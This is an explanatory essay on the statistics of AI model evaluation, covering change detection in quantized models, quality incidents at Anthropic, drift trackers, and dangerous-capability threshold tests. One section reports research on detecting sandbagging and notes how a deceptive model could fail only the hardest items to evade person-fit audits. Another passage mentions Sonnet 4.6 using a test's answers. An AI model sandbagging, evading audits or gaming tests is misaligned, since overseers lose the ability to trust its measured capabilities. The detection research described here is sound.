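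The limit also assumes that the prompts are independent. If 100 prompts come in families of ten paraphrases, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 53 independent prompts. The upper limit then rises from 3% to between 5% and 6%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, since it comes from a formula for variances. Sampling several responses to the same prompt doesn't add new prompts either. In Kaur's example, the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. The card gives the number of prompts, not responses, so readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

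Developers sometimes omit the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% failure rate reported without a denominator or rounding rule doesn't even establish that there were no failures.

The rule of three applies to random subsets, not to items chosen for their information, which are usually harder than average for the model. Their difficulty could in principle be an advantage, because a well-aimed test may expose a fault sooner than a random one. Kaur measures a test's value by how much more often it provokes a failure in an unsafe model than in an acceptable one. In one hypothetical case, an adaptive attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts answered without a failure, if unsafe models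 fail on 0.1% of the benchmark's prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%.

It is unclear whether items selected by IRT have this advantage for a new kind of failure, because the method chooses them for how well they separate earlier models. An evaluator could check by running the subset on a model known to have the fault. Kaur recommends this kind of positive control for any test whose clean results will be used as evidence. If the subset misses the fault in that model, a clean result on another model is very weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

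## Detecting a loss of capability

A developer that shrinks a model, fine-tunes it or moves it to new hardware usually still has the original version. It can run both versions on the same static subset and look at the items whose results changed. Detecting a change this way is easier than estimating either version's score on the full benchmark, because the error shared by the two versions cancels out.

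### Counting the items that changed

Suppose both versions score about 50% and 10% of items change result between them. On 250 random items, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The 90% of items with the same result in both versions add nothing to the difference between the scores, so the standard error of the difference is only √(0.10/250), or 2.0 points.

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. It ignores every item that both versions passed or both failed. Here is an example with 250 items:

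| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 156 | 19 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 69 |

The score fell from 70.0% to 64.8%. Of the 25 items whose results changed, 19 were losses and 6 were gains. If the new version were as good as the old one, each changed item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of at least 19 losses would then be 0.7%, so the result is strong evidence of a real decline. An evaluator who compared only the two percentages, as if they came from separate sets of items, would calculate about an 11% chance of a drop this large and might dismiss it as noise.

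McNemar's original statistic, (losses − gains)²/(losses + gains), relies on an approximation and treats gains and losses alike. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the coin-toss probability exactly and count only an excess of losses as evidence. Their exact one-sided test is more sensitive to a decline but cannot detect an improvement.

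The number of items needed follows from their formula for the test's power, its chance of detecting a real drop. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it is roughly

N = 6.2 × f / d²

where f is the share of items that change and d is the drop in the score, both as fractions.

| Drop in score | 5% of items change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 120 | 250 | 490 |
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |
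| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |

The exact test needs somewhat more items than this because it counts in whole numbers. With 25 changed items, it would detect the five-point drop 73% of the time.

Very small subsets can detect only large losses. A result cannot be significant at the 5% level with fewer than five changed items, even if all of them are losses, because if gains and losses were equally likely, four changed items would all be losses 6% of the time. If 10% of results change, a 25-item test will usually have two or three changed items, which is too few. A 100-item test will have about ten, and at least nine of them must be losses for the result to be significant, which is a net fall of eight points.

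The test weights every item equally, so a significant result means the model got worse on the items in the subset. If the evaluator drew those items at random, this is evidence that the model also got worse on the full benchmark. If a selection method chose them, the inference is less clear.

### Evidence from models made cheaper to run

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon applied the test to models that had been *quantized*, meaning that some of their numbers are stored with fewer bits to save memory and time. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion. They also tested a version of the smaller Llama from which other developers had removed many connections. The 25,282 test items (20,282 for the largest model) came from six benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction following, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

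The table shows some of the results. A negative drop means the altered version scored higher. The attention cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has processed.

| Model and change | Drop in points | Items changed | Chance of such a drop if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same set-up run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | 63% |
| Llama 8B, different processors | −0.14 | 2.7% | 92% |
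| Llama 8B, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 60% |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.002% |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | under 0.001% |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 10.6% | 0.001% |

The 0.79-point drop came from 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. By the formula above, detecting a drop of this size with 80% power takes about 9,000 items. A random subset of 250 items would detect it only about 11% of the time, not much more often than it would give a false alarm for an unchanged model.

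These results are also a reply to Dutta and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that accuracy is a poor way to detect degradation because quantized models scored within about two percentage points of the originals even though many individual answers had changed. They proposed counting the changed answers instead. Kübler and colleagues object that two points is an arbitrary limit that doesn't account for sampling error, and that much smaller drops are statistically clear when the evaluator compares results item by item.

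Answers also often change in models that have lost no capability. Running the small Llama again with the same settings changed 331 results, even at temperature zero, because tiny rounding errors can change the course of a long answer. Nearly all of these changes were on mathematics problems. The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same share of items, but one had slightly more gains than losses, while the other was measurably worse. The number of changes shows that a new version behaves differently from the original, but only the balance of losses and gains shows whether it is less capable.

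#### Losses confined to one subject

A test that pools all the items can miss a loss in one area. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a *max drop* test, which finds the benchmark with the most significant drop and calculates how often chance alone would produce a drop that large on any of the six. In their simulations, this test worked best when performance had fallen on only one benchmark, and the pooled test worked best when it had fallen equally on all of them.

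The pooled score of one 8-bit version of the small Llama fell by only 0.11 points, which is well within the noise. But on GPQA it had 17 losses and 4 gains, and the max drop test gave a probability of 1.4%. This could still be a false alarm, since the researchers tested many versions and flagged a model if any of three tests gave a result below 5%. A random subset of 250 items would include only about 12 from GPQA, and probably none of the 21 that changed.

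#### Repeated runs

Repeated runs of an item are not independent evidence, so an evaluator should not enter them in McNemar's test as separate items. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs for each item and use a *permutation test*:

1. For each item, subtract the new version's average from the old version's.
2. Average these differences to get the observed drop.
3. Reverse the sign of each difference at random, as if the versions had swapped places on some items, and calculate the average again.
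4. Repeat this many times. The share of random averages at least as large as the observed drop is the probability that chance would produce it.

They tried this test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with 24 runs per question on GPQA and the mathematics competition AIME 2025. The test found no decline when they reran the same model or used an 8-bit attention cache. It detected a seven-point drop when they cut the model's context from 128,000 tokens to 32,000.

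### Which items reveal a loss

Running an item costs money but does not affect the result if both versions of the model score the same on it. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items whose scores are unlikely to change. This raises the question of whether compression methods select the items whose scores do change.

To find items likely to change, the researchers ran the small Llama ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3. They then removed the items it passed every time or failed every time, which left a little over half of the benchmark. This subset contained 86% of the items whose results changed with 4-bit weights and 89% of those that changed with the 8-bit attention cache. If it kept losses and gains in proportion, it would detect a decline about as well as a random subset with 86% to 89% of the items. But these figures count both losses and gains, and the losses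 matter more.

Those items were unstable for one particular model. Methods such as IRT choose items that separate many different models, and in theory the two kinds overlap only under certain conditions. If a model's ability falls slightly, its chance of passing an item falls by roughly

a × P(1 − P) × (fall in ability)

so the most affected items are broadly those with the highest Fisher information at its ability level. Consider an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. If a model falls from θ = 0 to θ = −0.5, its chance of passing drops from 50% to 27%. If a stronger model falls by the same amount, from θ = 3 to θ = 2.5, its chance drops only from 99.8% to 99.3%. Items that separate average models well would therefore barely register a moderate loss in a strong one.

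The overlap also depends on the kind of loss. Suppose a server fault ruins a random 5% of a model's answers. On 100 items that the model always passes, the fault would cause about five losses and no gains, which is just enough for a significant result. On 100 items that the model passes half the time, two runs would differ on about 50 items even without a fault, and with it they would still differ on about 50, split into about 26 losses and 24 gains, which looks like chance. Many compression methods discard easy items, which are the best ones for detecting this fault.

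Neither of the studies closest to this question tested it. Kübler and colleagues did not try items chosen for their spread across models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* suggests using short IRT tests to detect changes from quantization and fine-tuning, but its experiments include neither. A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could choose a subset using ordinary calibration models, run it on a model and a quantized version known to be worse, and compare the losses and gains with those on a random subset of the same size.

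### Faults in deployed models

In Kübler and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 4-bit weights scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. A spot check with different serving software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the first program. By the formula above, about 20 random items would be enough to detect a failure this large. The faults that developers have reported in their commercial services were harder to find.

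#### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. The company traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

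The first bug dates from 5 August, according to snowan's notes on Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list countermeasures for every cause until 12 September. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor, each needing its own optimisations, so a test on one could miss a fault on another.

The bugs were also intermittent, so they were much harder to detect. If a fault affects only a tenth of requests, the average drop is a tenth as large. An evaluator would then need a hundred times as many items to detect it, assuming the same share of items changes by chance.

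#### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, which it accepted as a trade-off until users objected. It reversed the change on 7 April.
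- On 26 March, it introduced a feature to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug instead cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

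Anthropic acknowledges that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

Several weeks of internal testing found no sign of a decline from the length instruction. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the drop was three percentage points and 10% of results changed, detecting it reliably would take about 690 items. A random subset of 100 items would detect it roughly one time in four at best.

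The memory bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so a test of short, uninterrupted tasks would have missed it no matter how many items it included. None of the three changes affected the programming interface that other developers use, so a benchmark run through that interface would not have detected them. To detect such faults, an evaluator has to test the product in the form customers receive and under the conditions in which they use it.

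Anthropic says it will now run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it also plans a waiting period and a gradual release. It says users' reports, particularly those with specific, reproducible examples, allowed it to find and fix the problems.

### Independent daily trackers

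Outsiders have begun to monitor commercial models themselves. MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro every day and publishes the success rate. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the size of change that the tracker treats as statistically significant:

| Results combined | Number of task runs | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points |
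| One week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

Combining days makes the tracker more sensitive to lasting declines but dilutes short ones. In August 2025, a faulty software update degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025). A ten-point fall lasting that long, about a third of a week, would be below the daily threshold. It would lower the weekly average by only 3.4 points, which is below the weekly threshold too.

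In January 2026, the tracker showed a decline of about 4% over the past month, which prompted a long discussion on the forum Hacker News, preserved by the site frontpage. A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark on which SWE-Bench-Pro is modelled, argued that much of the change in the score could come from running only 50 tasks, once a day. They recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. They also pointed out that overloaded servers could affect the score. Other participants replied that users would want a tracker to detect that.

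MarginLab's developer has acknowledged that the daily results are too noisy to be very useful and that the weekly ones are more sensitive. Cost is the obstacle to running more tasks. At Anthropic's standard prices, 50 tasks a day would cost about $100 to $150, so running 300 tasks five times each would cost about $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

Another participant questioned the significance calculation. The tracker seemed to check whether the new score fell outside an interval around the old one, a method that leaves out the uncertainty in one of the two scores. If both scores came from a single day's 50 tasks and were independent, the threshold should be nearly 20 points instead of 13.8. The objection is weaker when the old score is an average over many days.

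If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, it could also gain precision by comparing results task by task. If a fifth of the tasks changed result between two ordinary days, a difference of only about nine points between a day's score and the long-run average on the same tasks would be statistically significant. This would make the tracker better at detecting changes on those 50 tasks, but no better at measuring how Claude Code performs on others.

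A member of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the agent's software on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This confirmed that something had gone wrong, but the fault probably doesn't explain the whole decline. One participant noted that the chart began on 8 January, about three weeks earlier. A fault present on three of 21 days would have to lower the score by 28 points on those days to reduce the average by four. Noise or other updates to Claude Code may have caused the rest of the decline.

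Testing every day also produces false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a tracker would report about 18 significant changes a year for a product that never changed. AI Stupid Level (2026), another tracker, tries to avoid this with a *Page–Hinkley* detector, which accumulates evidence over several days. In one common form, the running total after each day is

new total = max(0, old total + usual score − today's score − allowance)

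and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. With an allowance of one point and a limit of 18, for example, a lasting five-point decline adds four points a day and triggers an alarm on the fifth day. A two-day fault of the same size adds only eight points, and the total then drains away. As of 13 November 2026, the site had detected no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5 on its coding, reasoning or tool-use tests, based on 50 to 52 days of results. This is reasonable evidence against a large, lasting loss on those tests, but a fault like the one in August 2025 could have come and gone without an alarm.

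### Deliberate changes in behaviour

A model may also perform differently because it recognises it is being tested. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, a term that usually means deliberate underperformance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect it with three audits that use item response theory and past results.

For the first two, they used 196 direct harmful requests from HarmBench. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The prompt applied to every item (*uniform* sandbagging), only to the model's weakest category of harm (*targeted*), or only to items containing a trigger phrase (*triggered*). Since models pass HarmBench items by refusing, the added caution made them look safer than they normally are. The experiment therefore tests whether an auditor can notice a change in behaviour, and it does not involve a model hiding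 a skill.

#### Improbable patterns of answers

The first audit uses *person-fit*, a statistic examiners developed to detect cheating and careless answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. The probability that it passes both easy items and fails both hard ones is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The probability of the reverse is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, though both patterns give a score of 50%.

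The version used here, called l_z, compares the log-probability of the model's answers with the value expected at its estimated ability:

l_z = (observed log-probability − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

A very negative value means the model's answers fit its estimated ability poorly. The researchers flagged any run at or below −0.87. Of 171 ordinary models, 10% fell below that value, so this threshold sets the false-alarm rate at 10%. They tried three wordings of the prompt: a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive.

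| Scope | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit detects most selective sandbagging without any earlier results from the model. It misses most uniform sandbagging, because a model that is more cautious on every item looks just like a stricter model. The numbers of runs are small, so even if all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 90% figure would extend from about 75% to 97%.

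The results were almost the same with 100 items as with 196. Under the plain instruction, the shorter test flagged all 11 targeted runs and 1 of the 11 uniform ones. But person-fit depends on items of different difficulty. If a model had a 50% chance of passing every item, all patterns of answers would be equally likely and none could look suspicious. An adaptive test aims for items close to that level because they measure ability most efficiently, but those items are poor ones for this audit.

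#### Comparison with an earlier ability estimate

The second audit estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares it with an earlier estimate. It flags a run if the two differ by more than the smallest gap a 40-item test can resolve at that level. Uniform sandbagging raised the ability estimate by a median of 1.69 units, while the selective kinds raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The audit flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including every one that person-fit had missed under the plain and persona prompts. Together, the two audits detected 94% to 97% of runs in each scope. Their combined false-alarm rate is at least 10%, because person-fit alone flags 10% of ordinary models.

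This check works only if the auditor trusts the earlier estimate. A model that had behaved the same way in every test since its release would show no shift, and a new model has no earlier result to compare against.

The models in both audits were also only following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to deceive might vary its answers more skilfully and be harder to catch. For example, a model trained to appear weaker on a capability test could fail only the hardest items, if it could judge how hard each one was. Its answers would then look like those of a less able model, and person-fit would not detect the deception.

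#### Response fingerprints

The third audit compares a model's answers, item by item, with answers collected earlier under the same name. It can detect when a provider has substituted another model of similar ability. The researchers collected new answers to 500 items from each of 16 model services and matched them to their records, correctly identifying 13 of 14 distinct models. Two other catalogue entries were indistinguishable, apparently because both served the same model.

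Item-by-item comparison can detect differences between models that a short ability test misses. Among 134 models, 40-item tests could separate 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs on at least one of the eight benchmarks. Of the 41 pairs they could not separate, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same company, the closest cases here to two versions of one model. Yet the models in the 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items across all the benchmarks.

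An evaluator using a fingerprint needs a baseline for ordinary variation, which depends heavily on how they mark the answers. When the researchers ran the same services again, the median share of results that changed was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, which they marked with a classifier, but 25% on TruthfulQA, which they marked by text similarity. One service's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, while resampling would have explained differences on only 2.0%. Its behaviour had clearly changed, but to tell whether the model had become more or less truthful, an auditor would count the items it newly got wrong separately from those it newly got right, as in McNemar's test.

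## Deciding whether a dangerous-capability threshold has been crossed

A developer can detect lost capability by comparing two versions of a model, but to decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, the developer has to compare a single score with a fixed cutoff.

### A cut-off at half of 42 problems

Anthropic has published a detailed record of a small test it used to decide whether a threshold had been crossed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2). One threshold is a checkpoint for autonomy, defined as the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that would take an engineer two to eight hours. To test for this ability, Anthropic used the 42 valid problems in SWE-bench Verified that should take a person more than an hour. The cut-off was an average pass rate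 above 50% over ten runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives the first results in the table. The list of problems later grew from 42 to 45, which raised the cut-off from 21 problems to 22.5.

| Model | Date | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 18.4 of 42 | 44% |
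| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48% |

Anthropic chose the problems for their difficulty and did not use them to estimate a score on all 500, so they are not a compressed subset in the usual sense. But they still represent the wider range of work an engineer does, so the size of the sample matters in the same way.

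Anthropic calls this a *rule-out* test. A score below the cut-off is evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a score above it only means that the test can no longer rule the capability out. For example, a second checkpoint test consisted of a single task, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, with a cut-off of 20% successful attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both exceeded the cut-off. Anthropic declared the test saturated and still released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

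No model in the table crossed the cut-off on the harder problems, but the test played a smaller part in the decision as scores approached the cut-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that the model had roughly reached the benchmark levels set for ruling out the next autonomy threshold, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. On one suite of research tasks, it scored 0.604 against a cut-off of 0.6. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could replace such a researcher.

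By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already met the security requirement attached to the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, so one or two more solved problems would not have triggered new safeguards. The company expected to discontinue most of its automated research tests because they no longer helped rule anything out. In its September 2026 account of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) instead cites an internal test built from engineering problems its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, below the 85% Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff.

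### How often a small test gives the wrong verdict

If the 42 problems were a random draw from a much larger population of similar tasks, Opus 4's score of 39.5% would have a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95% interval of about 25% to 54%, which includes the cut-off. This interval is somewhat too wide because it assumes one run per problem, and Anthropic averaged ten. If differences between runs made up 26% of the variance, as they did for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, the interval would be about 27% to 52%. It would widen again if models tend to pass or fail problems from the same software project together.

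The table shows how often a model that is truly above 50% would score below it, again assuming one run per problem.

| True pass rate | 42 problems | 100 problems | 250 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40% | 34% | 26% | 19% |
| 55% | 26% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| 60% | 9% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A model with a true rate of 55% would therefore go undetected about one time in four. Adding problems would help, but SWE-bench Verified has no more valid problems of this length.

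The 2026 results were closer still. If all pass rates were equally likely beforehand, a score of 21.7 out of 45 would leave about a 40% chance that Sonnet 4.6 could solve more than half of the wider population of items. But 42 items would be plenty to distinguish Opus 5.5's score of 55.8% on the newer test from the 85% level. How large a test needs to be depends mainly on how far the model's score is from the cut-off.

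Anthropic could instead define the checkpoint by these particular problems. The only error would then come from variation between runs. With the same 26% share, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about half a problem. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.8 problems below the cut-off, so it probably was below it in this narrower sense.

But that definition needs a separate argument that solving half of these problems corresponds to the ability Anthropic is worried about. The problems take more than an hour, while the checkpoint concerns tasks of two to eight hours, so a model that fails most of the problems should also fail most of the longer tasks. The harder part is showing that bug fixes in public Python projects represent a wide range of engineering work.

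The scores may also have a ceiling. They rose by less than one problem from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic reports that the score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about new patterns, rose from 37.6% to 68.8% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Progress in software engineering may have slowed, or some problems may be impossible to pass, for instance because their graders reject correct solutions. If nine of the 45 problems were impossible, Sonnet 4.6 would have solved 60% of the rest.

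An evaluator would have to read the failed attempts to find out, and would need to check the successful ones too. Sonnet 4.6 beat the threshold on a forecasting task in two runs, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that the model had used the test's answers in both.

### A rule that requires four results

LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice benchmark of biology research skills. Anthropic used four of its parts, which cover interpreting figures (FigQA), understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. A model reached the threshold only if it matched or beat the human baseline on all four.

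Opus 4 did so on three parts but was far below the baseline on FigQA. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 scored slightly higher on those three and slightly lower on FigQA, at 46% compared with 48%. Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on the same three parts but remained below it on FigQA, at 69%.

A rule like this makes misses more likely. Suppose a model is slightly better than people at all four skills and has an 80% chance of scoring above the baseline on each part. If the four results are independent, it will pass all four parts only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Shortening the parts would make each result noisier and a miss even more likely. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid misses could require further testing after any two or three results above the baseline.

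Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a tool for cropping images to zoom in on details, so the rise in the FigQA score from 46% to 69% may reflect the tool as well as the model. None of these three Opus models met the rule. The threshold tests for Opus 4.6 don't include the subset. Anthropic left out tests that had become saturated with Opus 4.5.

### Tests designed to reach a verdict

Most compression methods are designed to reproduce an average score, so they choose items that represent the whole benchmark. A pass-or-fail decision needs different items. Nearly all of them can be items that distinguish models just below the threshold from models just above it, because it doesn't matter whether a model far below the threshold would score 10% or 20%.

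#### Items near the cut-off

Items are most informative when their difficulty matches the model's ability. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2, and a benchmark's difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3. If the threshold is at θ = 0, an average item gives a third as much information there as an item with a difficulty of 0. If it is at θ = 3, an average item gives a sixth as much as an item with a difficulty of 3. A representative subset would therefore need three to six times as many items as one targeted at the threshold to judge the same model equally well.

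Dangerous-capability thresholds tend to be at the top of the scale, where targeting helps most but difficulty estimates are least reliable. Anthropic got around this by selecting problems by how long they should take a person. This doesn't require results from earlier models, but a problem that takes people a long time isn't necessarily hard for an AI model.

#### Stopping when the answer is clear

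The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* during the Second World War for inspecting batches of goods. The test compares two hypotheses after every result and stops as soon as the results support one sufficiently more than the other. Some exams for people use the same idea. For example, the US nursing licence exam can end early once there is 95% confidence that a candidate is above or below the passing standard.

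Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a model that passes 40% of the relevant tasks from one that passes 60%, with at most a 5% chance of either error:

1. Start with a ratio of 1 and draw a task at random.
2. If the model passes, multiply the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If it fails, multiply the ratio by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.
3. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, conclude that the model is above the threshold. If it falls to 1/19, conclude that the model is below it.
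4. Otherwise, draw another task.

Each pass cancels one failure, so the test ends when the model has eight more passes than failures, or eight more failures than passes.

| True pass rate | Average number of tasks | Chance of an "above" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37 | 4% |
| 50% | 64 | 50% |
| 60% | 37 | 96% |
| 80% | 13 | over 99.9% |

A fixed-length test would need about 75 tasks to achieve the same error rates at 40% and 60%. The sequential test needs half as many on average, and far fewer when the model's true rate is far from the threshold. It saves few tasks when the true rate is close to 50%, and an evaluator would normally set a maximum length.

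The two errors can have different limits. With a 1% limit on misses and 10% on false alarms, the test flags a model after six more passes than failures and clears it after twelve more failures than passes, so clearing a model takes more evidence than flagging it. Under these limits, a model that passes 60% of tasks has a 0.7% chance of being cleared, and one that passes 40% has a 9% chance of being flagged.

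Anthropic's virology tests, long tasks in which the model works through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus, also have three possible outcomes. A score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% counts as strong evidence for it, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two tasks, both in the middle range. Under Wald's method, an evaluator would then run more tasks of the same kind. Anthropic also used expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to obtain dangerous help from the model, and trials with human participants. Both can reveal weaknesses in the model that more virology tasks would miss.

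#### A margin set by the cost of a miss

A developer with a fixed test can protect itself against misses by setting the working cut-off below the real threshold. How far below depends on the costs. If a miss is L times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds

1 / (1 + L)

The table gives the highest score that would clear a model when the real threshold is 50%, assuming that all pass rates are equally likely beforehand and each problem is run once.

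| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Apply safeguards above this probability | Clearing score, 42 problems | Clearing score, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% | 40% | 47% |
| 19 times | 5% | 37% | 46% |
| 99 times | 1% | 32% | 45% |

If missing a crossed threshold is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, Opus 4's score of 39.5% would be just low enough for it to be judged below the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad, Opus 4's score would be too high, but Sonnet 4's 36.7% would still be low enough. No later model in Anthropic's record would be judged below the threshold in either case. Averaging ten runs would raise the maximum allowable scores on the 42 problems by a point or two.

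A short test can thus be made as safe as a long one, but it produces many more false alarms. At a cost ratio of 19, a model with a true rate of 40%, well below the threshold, would fail to clear the 42-problem test 64% of the time. With 500 problems, that would happen 0.2% of the time. A developer who uses the short test therefore spends less on testing but more on unnecessary safeguards or further evaluation.

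### Too few tasks at the top of the scale

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. These are three of METR's estimates as first published; it later revised some of its figures.

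| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 5 min to 4 h 25 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 14.5 h | 6 h to 98 h | 16 |

METR warned that the last estimate was extremely noisy because Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated its tasks. A simplified example shows why this makes the interval so wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take eight hours, there are ten of them, and a model passes seven. Assume also that the odds of success fall by 45% each time the length of a task doubles. The calculation is then:

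1. A pass rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33 to 1. To reach even odds, the task length must double about 1.4 times, so the estimated horizon is 21 hours.
2. The 95% Wilson interval for seven passes out of ten is 40% to 89%.
3. If the true rate is 40%, the horizon is about 5 hours. If it is 89%, the horizon is about 92 hours.

If the model passed 70 of 100 eight-hour tasks, the interval would narrow to between 13 and 35 hours. Adding hundreds of ten-minute tasks would hardly help, because the model would pass nearly all of them. In practice the interval is even harder to determine, because METR has to estimate how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and much of that evidence also comes from the longest tasks.

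If a developer set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the interval for Opus 4.6 would be too wide to show whether the model had crossed it. Compressing such a suite would be particularly risky if the method removed some of the few long tasks because weaker models had all failed them.

### What lighter tests may decide

Developers' policies generally use automated tests to determine whether a model needs closer evaluation, and rely on other evidence for harder judgements. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Opus 4.1, a model needed comprehensive evaluation if it was "notably more capable" than the last model evaluated that way. The term meant either an improvement on automated tests equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic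 ran only automated tests, which it did voluntarily.

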